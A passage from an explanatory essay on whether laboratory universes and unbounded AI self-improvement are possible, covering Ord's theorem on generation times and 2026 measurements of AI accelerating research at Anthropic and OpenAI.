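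The engineering is far beyond anyone's ability. The false vacuum would be about 10^60 times as dense as an atomic nucleus. The total energy is less of a problem, since 10 kilograms of mass is equivalent to a little over 200 megatons of TNT, about four times the largest nuclear test. The difficulty is squeezing that energy into a space about a hundred billion times narrower than a proton.

Even if somebody can make the material, they would also need an initial singularity, also known as a white hole. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, a bubble large enough to become a universe has to start expanding so fast that it must have begun as one. Guth and Edward Farhi proved this in 1987 for spherical bubbles, assuming that the pressure of matter never exceeds its energy density. Matter can leave a white hole but never enter it. The big bang may have been a white hole, but nobody has seen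 another or knows how to make one.

Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, looked for a way around this with quantum mechanics. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Make a bubble too small to become a universe, which doesn't require a white hole. Left alone, it would grow to a maximum size and collapse.
2. Wait for it to "tunnel", a quantum jump across a barrier that it doesn't have the energy to climb. It becomes a larger bubble of the same mass.
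3. The larger bubble inflates and detaches.

The calculation has an admitted flaw. The usual method requires a smooth geometry connecting the small bubble to the large one, and none exists. Guth and his colleagues defined a substitute, called a "pseudomanifold", and conjectured that it gives the right answer. Three other physicists reached the same result by a different method, which Guth found reassuring.

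By this calculation, the chance of success depends on the energy of the false vacuum. At the energy Guth uses in his examples, the chance is so small that he treats it as zero for any laboratory, but at about a thousand times that energy it would be high. The bubble also has to survive long enough to tunnel. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (2006) argues that the bubble would collapse almost as soon as it formed, and examines starting with a magnetic monopole instead. This hypothetical particle, which has a single magnetic pole, has never been found.

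Some physicists think the second law of thermodynamics rules out the whole process, because it makes large decreases in entropy overwhelmingly improbable. In *Three Impossible Theories*, Susskind (2021) imagines Alice, who falls asleep in a universe like this one, with an entropy of about 10^120. While she sleeps, Bob surrounds her with a shell of matter that collapses into a black hole, and the tunneling takes place. Alice wakes in a tiny, rapidly expanding universe with far less entropy. The second law gives this a probability of about e^(−10^120), but the tunneling calculation gives a vastly larger one that doesn't depend on the entropy Alice started with. So either the calculation is wrong or the second law doesn't apply in this way to everything an observer can see. Susskind regards it as plausible but unproven that the law does apply in this way.

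*The Generalized Second Law implies a Quantum Singularity Theorem* (Wall, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion from a version of the second law of thermodynamics that counts the entropy of black holes. If this law holds, nobody can form a baby universe that becomes independent of its parent. The proof has gaps. According to *Modave lectures on energy conditions in quantum field theory and semi-classical gravity* (2026), strong quantum fluctuations could provide exceptions. The MIT Physics page on Guth describes the prospects for a laboratory universe as "a definite maybe", which is optimistic given these objections.

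### What the makers could control

Suppose both methods work. They would make very different kinds of creator:

| | Simulated world | Laboratory universe |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | An enormous computer and a detailed program | About 10 kilograms of false vacuum |
| Can the makers watch it? | Yes | No, once it has detached |
| Can they intervene? | Yes, even against its physical laws | No, once it has detached |
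| How long does it last? | While the computer runs | Independently of its makers |
| Main doubt | Whether anyone in it would be conscious | Whether physics permits it |

Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, point out that the makers of a laboratory universe might not know they had succeeded, because they could mistake it for an ordinary miniature black hole. One suggested test is to measure the radiation as the black hole evaporates, since one that contains a universe might radiate at a different rate.

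The makers also could not easily put anything into the new universe, because inflation would dilute any particles already there to almost nothing. The universe's matter forms later, when the false vacuum decays. Its makers would resemble the deist creator de Garis had in mind, while Bostrom's simulators are closer to a god who watches and works miracles. Whether either should be called God is a separate question.

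A superintelligence might solve the engineering problems of both methods by designing better computers or finding a new way to compress energy. But it would still have to obey the laws of physics, and if Wall's conclusion holds without exceptions, it could not make an independent universe, however intelligent it was.

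## What growth without limit requires mathematically

Tipler's collapsing universe and Solomonoff's shrinking doublings both rely on fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. In the growth equation, this happens whenever the exponent r is above 1, so in that equation any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this is mostly a side effect of the equation. Capability can outgrow every exponential and still be finite on every date. Ord considers such growth the default form of very fast growth once a model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

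### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. Its doubling time then shrinks toward zero, but that alone doesn't make it reach infinity in a finite time.

In Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals have a finite sum. If the first doubling instead took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the intervals would also shrink toward zero, but their sum would grow without limit. It would pass five years at the 83rd doubling and ten years at the 12,367th. By then, capability would have multiplied by a number more than 3,700 digits long, which is far beyond anything physically possible, but it would still be finite then and on every later date.

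Growth of this kind comes from a small change to the growth equation:

rate of improvement = k × A × log A

The logarithm of A rises with the number of digits in A, so doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the percentage growth rate. A therefore grows as a double exponential, which means that its number of digits grows exponentially. If A rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second, 100 million in the third and 10^16 in the fourth. An exponential with the same first year would reach only 100,000 in the fourth.

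Ord describes one way AI research might follow this equation. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose they learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to log A. Their total contribution is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil gave the same reasoning in 2003. He preferred this equation to ones that reach infinity because he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

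But the equation holds only under narrow conditions. If ideas get harder to find or researchers get in one another's way, growth can easily drop below exponential. If the logarithmic term is slightly stronger, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord would consider the whole possibility minor if improvement were really continuous.

### A test for infinity

To find out whether a given equation reaches infinity, one can add up the time that the climb takes. Suppose capability improves at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes less time at a higher speed. The total for the whole climb from the starting level A₀ is an integral:

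time to infinity = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A = A₀ to A = ∞

If this total is finite, and improvement never stops on the way, capability becomes infinite at that time. If the total is infinite, capability never does. The following table applies the test to four equations, starting from A = 2 and using natural logarithms and arbitrary units of time:

| Rate of improvement | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 | Time from 8 to 16 | Time from 2 to infinity |
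|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | never gets there |
| A × log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | never gets there |
| A × (log A)² | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The two middle rows show that a small change to the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Only the equation with the squared logarithm does, even though it starts slightly more slowly than the one without the square.

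*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) had already given conditions of this kind for self-improving AI. But it covers only continuous improvement, and the results change much more when improvement comes in rounds.

### Improvement in rounds

When an AI discovers a better training method, somebody, or the AI itself, has to train a new model with it before there is any gain in capability. Ord compares this loop to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. At a distance of 30 meters, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second apart. A continuous equation describes the howl well enough because the steps are so short, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

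Growth that reaches infinity when improvement is continuous can stay finite when improvement comes in rounds. Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A². The continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If instead each round lasts one unit and adds A² at the end, A has only risen to 2 by then, and the next four rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double-exponential, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of equally long rounds have ended and each has added a finite amount.

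Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with the spread of diseases and with nuclear chain reactions like the one in Fermi's reactor. The main result of the paper is a theorem about these rounds. Capability becomes infinite on a finite date if both of the following conditions hold, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite number.
- The gains add up to infinity.

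If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and their finite gains have a finite total. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many generations. But if the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

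The condition on gains is easy to meet. Adding one unit per round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. The condition on time is much stricter, because the rounds have to shrink toward zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec came across both a case that fails this condition and one that meets it when he revised Solomonoff's model. If the tenth generation of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as fast, and so on, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast and the hundredth ten thousand times, the rounds last 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total time is about 1.64 times the length of the first round.

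Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Ord shows this with two extreme examples. In one, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the other, the rounds shrink only slightly faster (the nth lasts 1/n^1.01), and the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. This process does reach infinity, in a little over eight years if its first round takes a month.

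If rounds of self-improvement stop getting shorter, larger gains per round can't make growth infinite by a finite date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. On a graph, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date has to become infinitely steep, but a finite rise over a fixed time always gives a finite slope.

Doubling time is a misleading guide to whether an AI will become infinitely capable, because it depends on both how long each round of self-improvement lasts and how large the gain is. An AI whose rounds always last a year might improve twofold in the first round, fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. Its average doubling time would be 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the next three. If this pattern continued, the doubling time would halve every year and approach zero,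 much as in Solomonoff's model, but the AI would never become infinitely capable.

### How much a minimum round length matters

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very slow. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If the model inside stays the same, the possible improvements soon run out.

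Such a floor changes the outcome of Solomonoff's model, where every round doubles capability and the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Without a floor, capability becomes infinite at month 48. If no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds still end at month 46.5, but the sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks. At month 48, capability has doubled six times, a 64-fold rise. After that it doubles once a month, and by month 60 it has doubled 18 times and is about 262,000 times its starting level.

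Other floors give very different results:

| Shortest possible round | Capability at month 48 | Capability at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 262,000 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months. In this example, a floor of three months would mean 16-fold growth a year once rounds have shrunk to that length. A floor of one month would mean about 4,000-fold growth a year. The length of the shortest possible round is therefore one of the most important numbers in the debate, even for people who never believed growth could become literally infinite.

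Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, extended Ord's argument to a version of the research-growth model in which improvements have to be deployed before they help. The amount of research at any moment therefore depends on how good the AI was a fixed time earlier. They proved that with any such delay, however short, the model never reaches infinity. With a return to research of about 1.39, the model without a delay reaches infinity in about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings so far itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

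The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay. It wouldn't apply if some improvements took effect at once and were strong enough to sustain growth alone. A self-improving scaffold is the obvious candidate, so the argument against infinity relies on both the theorem and Ord's separate, reasonable judgment that such fast loops soon stop producing gains.

Li and colleagues also considered what happens, in the model without a delay, if AI spends part of its effort on something other than becoming more capable, such as safety. If that share is constant, capability still becomes infinite, but later. To prevent this, the share has to grow with capability. At their central values, holding growth to an ordinary exponential would require a share of about 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

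*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar speed limit from a separate model. In this model, a small improvement in an AI's research ability either grows or fades from one development cycle to the next, depending on whether the feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of research. More computing power or staff can speed up progress, but the effect of the improvement can't multiply by more than a certain factor per cycle. If that factor is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, no matter how much the developer spends. Here too, only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback raises the limit.

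Growth could still be fast and large. A double exponential would reach any physical ceiling very quickly, and people living through it might be unable to tell it from a curve headed for infinity. But Ord's theorem rules out one shortcut in the argument for a godlike machine, which is to take evidence that each improvement makes the next one larger as evidence that capability will grow without limit by some date.

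### When only the measure becomes infinite

A real process could reach infinity on some measure of capability without anything miraculous happening. Suppose an AI does routine tasks and sometimes makes a mistake. Engineers can measure its reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right, or its mean time between failures. As reliability rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, failures fall from one in 10 tasks to one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the AI stopped making mistakes altogether, which would be hard to achieve but not paradoxical, its reliability would be 100% and its mean time between failures would be infinite.

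Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the center remains in any coordinates. Ord suggests that people who see a capability curve heading for infinity should ask which of these two kinds of infinity it is.

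The question matters for METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, because the horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI could perfectly complete the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. The AI might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A rising horizon also needn't make the rounds of improvement much shorter, because it measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not how fast the AI works.

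Models of a software intelligence explosion often measure efficiency. Infinite efficiency would supply unlimited AI labor, but more labor doesn't solve every kind of problem. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists. An explosion in efficiency could therefore produce any number of AI workers without making them all-knowing. Ord adds that these models may also underestimate the explosion, because AI could put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent, not just more efficient.

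A logarithmic scale, like that of chess ratings, makes exponential growth look linear, but it doesn't change whether a quantity grows to infinity by some date. Whether growth is super-exponential therefore depends on the scale much more than whether it reaches infinity does. But whether it reaches infinity also becomes ambiguous when one measure has a maximum, as a percentage does, and the other has none.

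### Why early data can't settle the question

In the example with the one-month floor, the models with and without a floor are identical for the first 46.5 months. An observer who had measured capability perfectly throughout would have seen five doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, and still not know whether capability would become infinite in six weeks or never. The theorem's conditions concern the whole future course of the curve, so data from a limited period can't show whether they hold.

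A steadily rising growth rate doesn't show that AI capability will ever become infinite. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows the formula e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and about three trillion times after two, but it would never be infinite. Anyone who relied on the usual growth equation would conclude from the first three months that the curve was heading for infinity.

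Ord still treats a return to research above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and a return below 1 as limited evidence against it. Near 1, tiny differences decide what happens, and the measurements are rough. This weakens the estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Tadepalli, which are both close to 1. Ord suggests also tracking how the return changes over time and how far generation times can fall, and proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

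Li and colleagues calculated how quickly an ideal observer could recognize an explosion. In their model, ideas arrive at random times, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate under steady exponential growth, but in an explosion each idea also makes the next one come sooner. The observer sees every idea and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer must decide which process is under way, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

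| Gain from each idea | Ideas the observer needs to see | Average time until the decision | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

The warning comes early if progress consists of many small ideas, but it may come too late to be useful if progress consists of a few breakthroughs. Real observers are much worse off than the one assumed here, since they see papers and new models instead of ideas and don't know how strong the acceleration would be. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is always enough to detect it. The months in the table were also calculated assuming no delay in the loop, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for actual AI.

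Fast progress alone is an even poorer sign. Burtsev points out that heavy spending can produce rapid progress even when feedback is weak, while a loop that has just become strong enough to sustain itself may at first look like ordinary growth. Data from a single company could also mislead. Suppose two companies each have a feedback loop at 70% of the strength needed to sustain itself, and each gains another 40% from the other's improvements. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would reach 110% of the required strength.

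### A curve in four phases

Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion has two limits, a floor on the generation time and a ceiling on capability. Together they produce a curve with four phases:

1. **Human speed.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work, and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential.
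3. **Machine speed.** The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. **Leveling off.** Capability approaches its ceiling, and growth fades.

The mathematics of runaway growth fits only the second phase. If each round in that phase took 10% less time than the last, for example, the mathematics could describe the phase very well and then fail as soon as the rounds stopped getting shorter.

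The simplest equation for the last two phases is the standard S-curve, where K is the ceiling:

rate of improvement = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Suppose capability starts out doubling every month at machine speed, and the ceiling is a million times higher than the level at which this pace begins. Capability would reach half the ceiling after about 20 months. At a tenth of the ceiling, it would still be growing at 90% of its full rate, with room for only a little over three more doublings. An observer would therefore have little warning of the plateau, just as there may be little warning of the acceleration.

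The picture assumes that each round at machine speed improves capability by the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't derive it from data, and the evidence that ideas get harder to find counts against it. If each round added only a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly in the third phase. The height of the plateau is also uncertain. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling and warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence.

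Ord also makes clear that a finite explosion isn't necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at today's pace. Safety research and public debate might not speed up nearly as much, and each new model could be a much bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the problems of moderately capable systems. The gap between competitors would also widen, with a three-month lead amounting to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

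## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Early data can show whether AI already helps to build better AI, and roughly how much, but not whether its capability would ever become infinite. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI does help, and that at least one leading company is advancing about twice as fast as before. It is much less clear whether this feedback could keep progress accelerating without ever more people and chips. The most careful calculation so far suggests it can't yet.

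### What the loop needs to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues made that calculation in September 2026. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which corresponds to a growth exponent above 1.

To test for it, they follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

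return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

If the product is below 1, each chain of improvements fades, as in Naam's estimate. At 0.6, for example, feedback raises the total gain to 2.5 times the original, but people still have to keep starting new chains. Because the numbers multiply, one weak step can limit the whole loop.

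Cunningham and colleagues could put rough numbers on two of the steps:

- **Return to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and compute that go into research.
- **Response of capability to algorithms: about 6.5.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. In these terms, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

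They had almost no evidence about the remaining step, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A gain of 4.5 points would then roughly double the research effort, which would in time double algorithmic efficiency and so add another 4.5 points.

One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

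Past data suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which would make the loop a little over half as strong as required.

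The 9% is a high estimate, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than labor. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor has the same weight in research output, making staff four times as productive raises output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. That is about a fifth of what the loop requires, which is at the upper end of what Naam's estimate implies.

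### How firm the 15% is

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, again on the assumption that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research gain needed per index point |
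|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the 9% from past data is already enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold since companies started using AI agents heavily, and correcting for that would push the threshold back up. So the calibration can't rule out that the loop already sustains itself, though under most plausible inputs it doesn't.

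The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model was much use to them. If the first 12 of the 16 points doubled what staff could produce and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

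The paper also gives another way to calculate the same number. Older estimates imply that one index point makes a given amount of AI labor worth 15 to 30% more. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by AI labor's share of the research budget. To reach the threshold, AI labor would have to make up about half of the budget if the increase is 30%, and all of it if the increase is 15%. Companies don't publish this share. It was probably still small in 2026, but it was growing very quickly, at least at OpenAI.

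### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the fullest account of one company's own use of AI. The other main figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), which announced a new family of models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
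| Anthropic | Share of new code that Claude wrote | From a few percent in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | 100 times as high after six months |
| OpenAI | Tokens used by internal AI agents | About 22 times as many after six months |
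| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026 |

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they advance. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But no engineer would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of work.

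OpenAI's hundredfold rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100% and this one must therefore have started below 1%. OpenAI also cautions that such figures don't measure research progress by themselves, and Naam found that the company's experiments had grown far more slowly than its token use.

The 26% is more informative, because it counts work that AI did largely without people. If that work took no human time, the same staff could get through about 1.35 times as much. The true gain is probably larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%. The speed of the change matters more than its size, and OpenAI reports a similar change. According to GovAI, by September OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take the company's staff days.

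Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees had reported a gain of about 50% and said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. The surveys clearly point to a gain, but its size is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey for its February risk report, and recommended a larger sample.

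Researchers also disagree about how much such a gain would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood's author guesses that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough. The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much research has to wait for things other than labor.

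To connect these figures to repeated improvement, Burtsev suggests multiplying the gain that AI could bring by the share that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, then dividing by the rate at which research gets harder. If the possible gain is twice that rate but only 40% of it survives, the result is 0.8, and the effect of each improvement fades from one model to the next. A company whose AI writes excellent code could still be in this position if its engineers can't review the code fast enough. Neither company has published enough to calculate this number.

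### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute, staff and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

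The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

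Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would now be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raises this to 2 times, an increase of about two-thirds.

The loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, feedback of constant strength s eventually makes progress 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as it would be with people and chips alone. A strength of 0.4 raises the pace by two-thirds, and 0.5 doubles it. METR's result therefore fits fairly well with the generous reading of past data, which puts the strength at a little over half, but the comparison is rough. If recent improvements have not yet had their full effect on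 research, the loop is stronger than the current pace suggests.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about ten months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. Epoch links that change to models that reason before answering and to more emphasis on reinforcement learning. So progress can nearly double in speed just because people find a better method. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the later speed-up came on top of the earlier one.

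METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI development through AI as an early warning. SiliconANGLE reported that in August the company said publicly that it had not reached this point but was less sure than before. The private version of the company's report put the speed-up just below 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore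 finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that naively extrapolating from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That may be right, but the trend began only in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI also contributed to it.

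### Experiments in which AI does the research

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Successive models have clearly become much better at one part of building AI. But people chose the goal, a clock measures the result, and speeding up a small test program doesn't by itself make the next Claude better.

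In another experiment, which gave AI more freedom, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

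This is good evidence that AI can do more than carry out instructions. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An improvement that works only on small models can't contribute to a loop of self-improvement, so whether the result transfers matters at least as much as the 97%.

A model's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of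 the time.

These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The human had chosen badly in every case, so even an average model would have had a good chance of winning. The rise over five months is more meaningful, because all the models faced the same cases.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes an example closer to literal self-improvement, in which GPT‑5.6 Sol, the company's main model at the time, worked on the software that runs it. The model rewrote the low-level code that performs its calculations, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small companion model that guesses its next words in advance, which made its text generation more than 15% more efficient.

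A 20% lower cost buys 25% more AI labor for the same money, and some of that labor can go into further improvements. This feedback loop is real, but these gains made the model cheaper without making it more intelligent. OpenAI also tested its models on a set of AI research tasks, where GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%. Terra, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family as Sol, scored 56.3%, so it may be possible to run many more AI researchers of nearly equal ability at once.

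Results on real work are less impressive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report in which the group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 15% calibration also uses this index to measure capability, but a top score evidently doesn't mean a model can do a research group's everyday work as well as its staff.

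### Agents that rewrite themselves

A system can improve many times without getting better at improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, centers on the distinction between the thing that changes, such as a model or its scaffold, and the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. In many systems the improver stays the same. Such a system may keep producing better agents for a while, but Good's argument depends on each improver building a better improver.

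Coding agents offer a way to test this, because they can edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, did so for 80 rounds. In each round, an agent from a growing collection proposed a change to its own code, and the system tested the result on programming problems. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A version in which the original agent made all the changes improved less, so becoming better programmers helped the agents improve themselves.

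The language model inside the agents never changed, however, so all the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as more precise ways of editing files. Newer language models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, so replacing the model raised scores more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around it did. This supports Ord's view that scaffolds can be improved in a fast loop, but that useful changes soon run out.

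Bad feedback can also stop the process or reverse it. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which language models tried to correct their own answers without outside help and sometimes made them worse. Such errors can accumulate over many rounds. A change that raises the test score may also damage an ability the test doesn't cover, and later versions then inherit the damage.

### Whether compute holds the loop back

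More AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments already took up about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the final training of the models it released took up only 10%.

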